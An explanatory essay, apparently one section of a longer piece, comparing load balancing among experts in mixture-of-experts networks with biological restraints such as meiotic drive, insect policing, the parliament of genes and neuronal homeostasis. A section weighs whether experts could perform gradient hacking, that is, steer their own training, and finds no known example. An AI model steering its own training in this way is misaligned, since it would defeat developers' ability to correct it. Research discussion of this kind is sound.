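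The barrier comes from sending each token to only one expert. If both experts ran on every token and the layer blended their outputs, giving expert 2 a little weight on B tokens would pull the output from 3x towards 2x and immediately reduce the error. Escape would then be possible, but a tiny share would regrow slowly. The second arrangement is also unstable under blending. While the experts are identical, nothing pushes the router towards either one, but if one weight is slightly above 3 and the other slightly below, the router starts to send the two kinds of token to different experts.

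### Steps that can make the model worse

Real training departs from exact gradient descent, and some of the departures allow an expert to gain while the loss rises.

Each update uses a small batch, which may not represent the data. In the toy layer, a batch containing only A tokens might push w₁ from 3 to 3.1. The error on A falls to 0.81, the error on B rises to 1.21, and the average rises from 1 to 1.01. An unrepresentative batch can also give an expert extra share by chance, and the feedback between router and experts can then enlarge its lead. But with randomly drawn batches, the errors in the gradient average out, so they don't consistently favour an expert that harms the model.

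Top-k selection is a different problem because it changes in jumps. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that a layer's output varies smoothly while the same experts are selected and jumps where a selected and an unselected expert tie. They also prove that a randomly drifting input eventually reaches such a tie. Small changes to the router can also cause jumps. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) points out that two nearly identical routers can select different experts.

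Under top-2 routing, a token might have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.99 for experts 1, 2 and 3. An update that raises the third score to 1.01 replaces expert 2 with expert 3 and changes the output by about 0.27(E₃ − E₂). The gradient used for the update did not reflect this switch, so the loss may jump upwards. If expert 3 does worse than expert 1 on this token, the task gradient then starts to lower expert 3's score. If expert 3 does better than expert 1, it can keep the token even though expert 2 would have done better still, because the gradient no longer depends on expert 2.

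In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such missed alternatives in four trained models. For each token in a correct solution, they compared the router's choice of experts with 32 other sets of the same size, sampled from the router's highest-ranked experts. They changed the selection in one layer at a time and measured the probability the model gave the actual next token.

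In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts hardly mattered for 79 percent of tokens on hard mathematics problems. On the 7 percent of tokens that were hardest to predict, the router's choice gave the next token an average probability of 40.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for the best set. The router picked the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8 percent of these tokens, while a random pick would do so for 3 percent.

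The gap of 20 points overstates how much a better router could gain, because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the right answer. The best of 33 sets will look good partly by luck. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be inflated where the actual next token was itself a lucky choice. When they retrained only the last layer's router to prefer the better sets, results on competition mathematics improved slightly in two models, but the gap on the hardest tokens did not shrink (19.2 points before and 20.5 after). Some tokens probably go to the wrong experts, but most of the measured gap may be impossible for any router to close.

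An established expert can therefore keep receiving tokens that another would process better. This makes the model perform somewhat worse, but the expert's protection comes from the training method and would apply equally to any expert in that position. The t haplotype, by contrast, disables its rivals with a product of its own genes.

### When the balancing loss pays for worse predictions

With a balancing loss, exact gradient descent lowers the sum of the task loss and the balancing loss, so the task loss alone can rise. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, note that the gradients of the two losses can conflict and distort the training of both the router and the experts.

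Suppose that 70 percent of tokens in the toy layer are of kind A and the experts have divided the work perfectly, with weights of 4 and 2. To make the loads equal, the router must send expert 2 some tokens of kind A, amounting to 20 percent of all tokens. The average squared error on these tokens is 4, so the overall error rises from 0 to 0.8. Expert 2 has gained load while making the model less accurate, but only because it was underused. The balancing loss normally takes load away from a dominant expert.

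A balancing loss can also blur the differences between experts in the router. Ahrac and colleagues point out that its gradient reaches every expert's router vector on every token, whether or not the router selected that expert. They trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the balancing method. In three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with a balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with expert biases. More similar vectors make it harder for the router to tell which expert suits a token, which harms the model without clearly benefiting any one expert.

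The "token gerrymandering" that Tao and colleagues observed is the closest parallel to gene drive. A pattern in the router's scores raised the busiest expert's load while making the model's predictions worse, as a driving gene raises its own transmission while harming its carrier.

Two differences remain. The pattern is in the router's scores, not in anything the expert computes, and it spread because it lowered the loss the developers had chosen. A different way of measuring balance could remove this fault in their objective. Even so, that one run shows a dominant expert can gain at the expense of the task.

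### Meiotic drive and gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which a model, or a part of it, steers its own training. The case for comparing it with meiotic drive starts with natural selection, which is an optimisation process like gradient descent and has repeatedly produced parts that spread at the expense of the whole. By this argument, parts of a network might exploit the rules of training in the way that some genes exploit the rules of inheritance.

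The comparison is openly speculative and covers two possibilities. A model might have goals of its own and adjust its behaviour so that training preserves them. Cancer is said to be the closest biological match. Alternatively, some circuits might resist being rewritten and so outlast others without any plan. This resembles meiotic drive, and should be most likely in parts of the model that gradients do not reach or where changes would raise the loss.

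The behavior of experts offers some support for the second possibility. Early leads persist, neglected experts recover slowly, and removing an established expert usually does damage. But training can still change a component that is hard to remove. Deleting the weight w₁ in the toy layer would do damage, yet gradient descent changes it whenever a small adjustment reduces the error.

An expert that is shielded from gradients also tends to have little influence. A dead expert's weights barely change, but it has almost no effect on the predictions, while a dominant expert receives more training than any other. The t haplotype can both stay intact and spread, because its chromosomal inversions keep recombination from breaking it up.

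Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) gives a general reason to doubt that a dominant expert gains at the model's expense. Gradient descent adjusts every connected parameter at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. If one part of a network causes errors in another, training weakens the harmful part, its inputs, its outputs and the other part's sensitivity to it. These updates don't depend on past usefulness, so a part that was once useful is still weakened if it later becomes harmful.

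Conjecture concedes that its argument has gaps in practice, including small batches, limits on gradient size and steps with no usable gradient. Top-k selection is one such step. The argument also assumes that a model's outputs do not influence its future training data. This holds for the model as a whole in most language-model pretraining, but not for a single expert, because what an expert learns affects which tokens the router sends it next. Experts are therefore a more plausible place to look for self-reinforcing patterns than most parts of a network. No one has yet found an example of gradient hacking in them, and attempts to build one by hand have also failed. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports finding neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

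### Influence without a goal

An expert can gain influence without having a goal. In the toy layer, expert 1 is a single number. It can process every token and leave none for the other expert, but it does not represent its load, the other expert or the training process, so nothing in it could count as wanting more tokens.

The post *Challenge* sets a much stricter standard for gradient hacking. Training must lead the network to a particular setting of its weights that is not the best available, and some part of the network must compute the gradient. A collapsed layer can meet the first condition, since it may settle on a poor solution, but nothing in the evidence on collapse suggests that experts compute the gradient.

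An expert's load could rise in the same way with or without a goal, so load figures cannot show whether it has one. A better test would change which outputs bring the expert more tokens while keeping the prediction task the same. It would be some evidence of a goal if the expert repeatedly shifted towards the outputs that now brought it more tokens, even when this made predictions worse and the ordinary gradients could not explain the shift. If its outputs kept following the task gradient, there would be no need to suppose that it had a goal.

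## Which biological restraints on competition does load balancing resemble?

Load balancing may work like one of nature's restraints on competition, even though a dominant expert is a poor match for a driving gene. Some of these restraints suppress conflict by stopping a gene or an insect from gaining at its group's expense. Others operate where there is no conflict, as when food runs short, a common type loses its advantage, or a cell regulates its own activity.

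### Fair meiosis and random routing

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of an animal's two copies of a gene an equal chance of reaching an offspring. Because their chances are equal, each copy can spread only by helping the animal have more offspring. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) traces this reasoning to the biologist Egbert Leigh, who set it out in 1971.

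Leigh also explained why driving genes do not take over more often. Genes on other chromosomes gain nothing from a driver but share the bodies it harms, so a mutation in one of them that suppresses the driver can spread. These genes are the great majority, and Leigh compared them to a parliament that prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at the common expense. The University of Oxford traces the phrase "parliament of genes" to his book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

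Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, calculated how strongly selection favours these suppressors. In his model, an animal with one copy of the driver passes it to a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of its eggs or sperm, and an animal with two copies has its fitness reduced by s. The driver settles at a frequency of p = δ/s. A suppressor on another chromosome then has an advantage of about

2p²(1 − p)δs.

The suppressor has an advantage because fewer of the offspring that inherit it also inherit the driver, so its carriers are healthier on average. With δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the driver's frequency is 0.5 and the suppressor's advantage is only about 0.125%.

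In this example, a suppressor next to the driver is ten times as likely to become established as one on another chromosome, because it can also protect itself from the driver. But far more genes lie on other chromosomes. If chromosomes are equally long and do not exchange segments, suppression is more likely to come from another chromosome when the genome has more than 1 + 1/(2δ) chromosomes. This threshold is 11 in the example and 2.25 for δ = 0.4, roughly the strength of the t haplotype averaged over both sexes.

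Suppression can also reduce an organism's fitness. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled genes that distort a trait of the whole organism, such as its sex ratio, to increase their own transmission. A suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does. In one of their examples, suppression reduces fitness by 15 percent and a distortion of strength k reduces it by a fraction 0.9k^1.5, so suppressors spread once k exceeds about 0.3. Selection among the distorters favours stronger ones, which pushes them towards that threshold. However, suppression does not always eliminate such genes. *Ancient gene drives* notes that some drivers seem to have persisted at stable frequencies for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years.

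The nearest equivalent of fair meiosis in a mixture-of-experts layer would be routing each token independently at random. Each expert would receive the same load on average, however well it performed, but also the same mixture of tokens. In the toy layer with two kinds of token, both experts would learn the weight 3 and the average error would stay at 1. Meiosis can randomise transmission without this problem because a gene's function in the body does not depend on its odds of reaching the next generation, whereas an expert's function depends on the tokens it receives.

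Hash routing assigns tokens by a fixed table, so, like random routing, it keeps an expert's load independent of its performance, but it preserves some division of labour. Neither method has a counterpart to the parliament of genes, because no part of the network spreads by restoring fairness.

### Policing in insect colonies

In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so a worker can have sons without mating. In many species, other workers or the queen eat the eggs that workers lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers explain in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that this policing reduces what a worker gains by laying eggs instead of working.

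Without policing, many workers should lay eggs. If most males are workers' sons and r is the relatedness among workers, the expected proportion of workers that lay is (1 − r)/(1 + r). This gives 14 percent when the queen has mated once (r = 0.75) and 54 percent for honeybees, whose queens mate with about ten males (r = 0.3). Yet in honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays.

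Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured how effective policing was by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid eggs, and counted workers with active ovaries as laying eggs. The table shows five of the ten species.

| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness among workers | Laying workers, colony with queen | Laying workers, colony without queen |
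|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 0.75 | 32% | 26.0% |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 72.3% | 0.58 | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) | 87.5% | 0.62 | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 100% | 0.51 | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) | 98.4% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36.4% |

Across all ten species, those with more effective policing had fewer laying workers (correlation of −0.94 after rescaling). Workers that were more closely related laid more often in colonies with a queen and less often in colonies without one, where policing stops. This would be expected if enforcement, rather than family ties alone, keeps most workers from laying. The evidence is correlational, and removing a queen changes more than the policing because her chemical signals also suppress workers' ovaries.

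Workers can gain by policing even though they leave no sons of their own. On the scale that Frank uses, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen mated with. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is therefore 0.75 if the queen had one mate and 0.3 if she had ten. When n exceeds 2, a worker gains genetically if a queen's son replaces another worker's son. Francis Ratnieks developed this argument into a full genetic model in 1988.

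Policing may also benefit a colony because the colony may produce more if its workers do not spend time on reproduction. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) contrasts this efficiency explanation with relatedness, and its analysis of 50 species found no apparent effect of relatedness on how many males were workers' sons. A later analysis of 90 species, described by Ratnieks and Wenseleers, did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14 percent of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 percent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Yet policing also occurs in some species whose queens mate once, so relatedness explains only part of the pattern.

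Over many generations, policed workers can evolve to stop trying to lay eggs, which Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call acquiescence, or to evade policing. Workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs that other bees leave alone, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker cells develop into dwarf queens, which make up 86 percent of the queens reared but head only 22 percent of colonies.

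Capacity limits are the balancing method most like egg-eating. The router still gives the busy expert high scores, as a worker still lays an egg, but the limit keeps some of the tokens from reaching that expert. A balancing loss acts earlier, by lowering the router's score for the busy expert. This is more like the behavior of some ants, which attack a laying worker until her ovaries shrink.

Policing by egg-eating targets workers' eggs and spares the queen's, so it makes reproduction more unequal, whereas a balancing loss makes loads more equal. Sanctions between species also differ from balancing. Soybean plants punish poor performance by cutting resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to fix nitrogen, but a balancing loss penalises a busy expert even if it performs well. The task loss is closer to a sanction, because it lowers the scores of experts whose outputs do worse than average.

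### Why equal shares remove the reward for selfishness

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argues that self-restraint among relatives is not enough to build complex societies, which also need enforced fairness. A short model shows why. In the simple form that Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, use, a member's fitness is

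w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄),

where z is its own selfishness and z̄ is the group average. The first factor is its share of the group's resources relative to an equal share, and the second is the group's total success.

Suppose three members of a group have z = 0.1 and the fourth has z = 0.2. The average is 0.125, so the fourth member's fitness is 1.4 and the others' is 0.7. If all four had z = 0.1, each would have a fitness of 0.9. Selfishness therefore benefits the selfish member but reduces what the group produces.

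Relatedness determines where this stops. If r is a member's relatedness to its group, including itself, a small increase ε in its selfishness comes with an average increase of rε in the group. Its share grows by a proportion (1 − r)ε/z, and the group's success shrinks by a proportion rε/(1 − z). These changes cancel when

z = 1 − r.

In a group of four unrelated members, r = 1/4 because each member makes up a quarter of the group. Their selfishness settles at 0.75, and each has a fitness of 0.25. Selfishness would settle at zero if the members were genetically identical.

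Frank's fuller model adds policing. If a is an individual's investment in policing and ā is the group average, fitness becomes

w = (1 − ca − dz)[ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄],

where c and d are the costs of policing and of competing. A fraction ā of the resources is now divided equally, and only the rest is open to competition. With ā = 1, a member's share no longer depends on its selfishness at all, so it can gain only if the group does better.

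Yet stronger policing can make members more selfish, as the table shows for r = 1/4 with both costs set to zero.

| Fraction divided equally (ā) | Equilibrium selfishness (z) | Group success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| 1 (in the limit) | 3 | 1 |

The group does better because policing blocks most of the added selfishness, but suddenly removing the policing would be disastrous. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish that bursts when brought to the surface. If competing harms the member that competes (d above zero), strong policing can instead make selfishness decline, because members bear that harm and gain little from competing.

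Policing can spread when rare if r < 1 − c. Low relatedness helps because group members are then highly selfish and do badly, so policing can leave them better off even when it takes a lot of their resources. Brandvain and Wade add that selection within each group still works against members who police, while selection among groups favours policing. They also found many stable mixtures of police and non-police short of Frank's optimum. Reaching that optimum could take on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate, or about ten billion generations if μ is one in 100,000.

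### Do experts have a selfish trait?

The first factor of the model has an exact counterpart in the softmax. If zᵢ = exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, its routing share is

pᵢ = zᵢ/(N z̄).

Raising one expert's score reduces the other experts' shares, just as raising one member's selfishness reduces the other members' shares in Frank's model. But routing has no counterpart to the model's second factor, through which higher selfishness throughout the group reduces the group's success. Adding 1 to all four scores in the earlier example (2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0) multiplies every zᵢ by 2.7 but leaves the routing shares and the layer's output unchanged.

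An expert also has little opportunity to manipulate its score, which the router computes. In an ordinary transformer, a layer's router reads vectors from earlier layers, and the layer's own output goes only to later ones, so an expert's output cannot affect its own selection in the same pass. (A model that sends tokens through the same layer repeatedly would be an exception.) The output can affect later selection through training, but the task loss raises an expert's score when its output is more helpful than average, so the expert gains tokens by being useful rather than selfish.

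Among the competing individuals Frank describes, removing differences in share aligns each member's interest with the group's. Equal loads help a mixture-of-experts model for a different reason, by keeping every expert in training. The experts have no separate interests to align, because they already learn from the same task loss before any balancing.

The deep-sea fish does suggest checking what happens to a balanced layer when the restraint is removed. OLMoE stayed fairly balanced on familiar text after its balancing loss was removed, but not after a switch to code. Its router seems to have learned to spread familiar text across experts without the loss. When expert biases keep the loads even, the router's scores before the biases are added can still strongly favor some experts, as the large gap between biases in Hernanz's first mixture layer suggests.

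### Crowding and the advantage of being rare

Ecologists explain many limits on growth without any reference to cheating. In the standard logistic model, a population of size n grows at a rate of

dn/dt = gn(1 − n/K),

where g is its growth rate when uncrowded and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can sustain. With K = 1,000, each individual's contribution to growth is 90 percent of the maximum at a population of 100 but only 10 percent at 900.

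Despite the similar name, a capacity limit works little like carrying capacity. It has no effect until an expert is full, and then every further token is rejected, so a fixed number of nest holes would be a better comparison than a gradually shrinking food supply. In the Switch Transformer, no other expert learns from a rejected token, whereas food that one animal leaves uneaten is available to its rivals.

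Negative frequency dependence, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common, is a closer match for a balancing loss. The sex ratio is the classic biological case. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so in a population of 20 males and 80 females, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female. Parents that produce more sons then have more grandchildren until sons are no longer scarce, which corrects the ratio without any central control.

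For two competing types, a simple version gives each a fitness of qᵢ − γpᵢ, where qᵢ is its quality, pᵢ is its share and γ is the strength of the penalty for being common. Their fitnesses are equal when

p₁ − p₂ = (q₁ − q₂)/γ.

If the first type's quality is 0.01 higher and γ is 0.04, the shares settle at 62.5 and 37.5 percent. With the same numbers, the balancing loss in the earlier example also left a gap of 0.25, so the better competitor keeps a lead in both cases.

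The comparison does not require experts to have interests. Its weak point is that rarity normally helps a biological type recover, whereas the push from a balancing loss shrinks as an expert's routing share falls. A crowding penalty is also not needed to keep every share above zero. In Mouzouni's congestion game, every expert keeps some load, but the proof of this relies on the softmax-like part of the model and would work without the penalty.

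Expert biases also produce negative frequency dependence, but the bias accumulates over past batches, whereas an ordinary disadvantage of being common depends only on the present share. When two experts reach equal loads, the better one therefore remains handicapped.

### Dividing the work into niches

Species can also coexist by using different resources, which ecologists call niche partitioning. If one bird species eats large seeds and another small ones, the first can become common without starving the second. A standard rule is that two species can coexist when each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. When their needs overlap completely, the better competitor eventually excludes the other.

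Specialised experts resemble these birds. In the toy layer, an expert that handles kind A gains nothing by taking tokens of kind B, because the other expert does better on them. But a division into niches does not make loads equal, because one kind of token may be more common. Experts can also have equal loads without occupying separate niches.

Hou and Yurtsever found that disturbing established niches may make a model forget more of its earlier training. When they continued training OLMoE directly on code, it reached a perplexity of 2.19 on new code with every balancing method they compared. On text like its earlier training data, however, perplexity rose from 5.46 to 7.21 with the balancing loss, 7.36 with the sign rule for expert biases and 7.39 with their integral controller. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55 percent to 49, 46 and 46 percent, respectively. The two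 bias methods balanced the loads far better but caused more forgetting. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the reassigned code tokens overwrote what experts had learned about other subjects, though they did not trace those changes in individual experts.

Niche partitioning therefore describes a state that balancing may help or hinder, depending partly on how varied the text in each balanced batch is.

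### How neurons regulate their own activity

The best match for expert biases may be homeostatic scaling in the brain. Synapses, the connections between neurons, often grow stronger when they help make the receiving neuron fire. A stronger synapse is more likely to make that neuron fire again, so activity can keep growing, much as an expert's lead does. Homeostatic scaling counters this over hours or days. A neuron strengthens its excitatory synapses when it has been too quiet and weakens them when it has been too active.

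The adjustment multiplies the strengths of all these synapses by roughly the same factor. If their strengths are 2, 4 and 6 and the neuron has been too quiet, they might become 3, 6 and 9. The neuron becomes more active but still responds most strongly to the same inputs, so the change can preserve what it has learned.

Similarly, an expert bias adds the same amount to one expert's score for every token in a batch. This changes how many tokens the expert receives but not which tokens score highest for it. Hou and Yurtsever found that the unbiased scores kept most of their dependence on subject under the bias methods, whereas the balancing loss made routing depend less on subject.

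The integral controller used for load balancing is particularly close to homeostatic scaling because it responds slowly and needs little information. Each batch has a fixed number of places, so the program can compare each expert's load with a constant target, regardless of how the other tokens are distributed.

The match is imperfect. The bias is added rather than multiplied, so it is more like a change in the threshold at which a neuron fires. Neurons can also all become more active together, while one expert can gain load only if others lose it. And a neuron regulates itself, whereas the training program adjusts an expert's bias from outside.

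### A point-by-point comparison

The table sets the biological restraints beside the balancing methods. "Evade" means a change in the restrained party that lets it escape the restraint.

| Restraint | Signal | What changes | Enforcer | Does the enforcer gain? | Can the restrained party evolve to evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair meiosis with suppressor genes | None needed for the equal draw | Chance of entering an egg or sperm | Meiosis and suppressor genes | Suppressors do, through healthier carriers | Yes, as new drivers |
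| Hash routing | Identity of the token | Nothing during training | Fixed table | No | No, there are no scores to raise |
| Worker policing | Who laid the egg | Survival of the egg | Workers or queen | Often, through relatedness or colony output | Yes, for example with eggs that resemble a queen's |
| Balancing loss | Current load | Router scores | Training program | No | Experts cannot, but router scores can exploit a flaw in the loss |
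| Carrying capacity | Scarcity of food or space | Births and deaths | None | No enforcer | Partly, by using new resources |
| Capacity limit | Tokens already accepted | Whether an expert processes a token | Training program | No | No |
| Negative frequency dependence | How common a type is | Success of that type | None | No enforcer | Partly, by becoming a different type |
| Niche partitioning | Availability of each resource | Which resources each species uses | None | No enforcer | Yes, by moving into another niche |
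| Homeostatic scaling | A neuron's recent activity | Strength of its synapses | The neuron | The animal does | Normally not, because neurons leave no offspring |
| Expert biases | Load over many batches | Which experts the router selects | Training program | No | No known case |

The balancing methods differ most clearly from suppressor genes and worker policing in who gains and how evasion arises. Developers gain from a better or faster model, but they are not members of the competing group. The closest thing to evasion is the "token gerrymandering" that Tao and colleagues observed, but it arose in the router's scores and did not require any expert to evolve.

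### Conflict suppression or regulation of a shared resource?

Load balancing resembles conflict suppression in its effect. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* describes policing, punishment, sanctions and randomised reproduction as ways to repress competition, because they let members gain only by increasing the group's output. Similarly, no expert in a balanced layer can keep getting more training data by taking it from the others, and this can benefit the model.

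The enforcer can also come from outside the group. Frank describes domestication, in which a host controls the microbes that live inside it. A host may stop microbes from moving towards the places from which they can reach new hosts, and it benefits immediately when this movement would have disrupted its development. Or it may randomise which microbes get through, which benefits it only later, as the microbes evolve to compete less. Developers are in a position rather like the host's. They can also compare whole models and keep the balancing methods that work best, much as competition between groups can favour those with better policing.

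The argument for comparing load balancing to regulation is that balancing doesn't depend on experts having different interests. Experts do not inherit a tendency to take tokens, and those that gain share usually do so because they reduce a loss common to the whole model. The training program divides a fixed supply of places among the experts so that all of them can learn and the devices stay busy. It would do this even if every expert were identical, whereas a colony of genetically identical workers would have no genetic reason to police selfishness.

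Regulation and conflict suppression can overlap, as they do in plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many plasmids produce a substance that slows copying, and more plasmids produce more of it, which keeps them from overburdening the cell. This regulates a shared resource. But a mutant that responds less to the substance can copy itself faster than its neighbours, so the plasmids are also in conflict. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* therefore studies their control of copying in terms of policing and obedience.

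Experts have no equivalent of that mutant in ordinary training, so balancing there is better described as regulation. A program that repeatedly cloned the busiest experts could change this. If it also copied each expert's router vector, and one vector happened to point strongly along the direction common to all tokens, that expert would score highly on nearly every token whether or not its output was the most useful. If copying depended on load alone, the trait could spread while the model got worse. A balancing method that held the trait back would then be suppressing a conflict in the biologist's sense.
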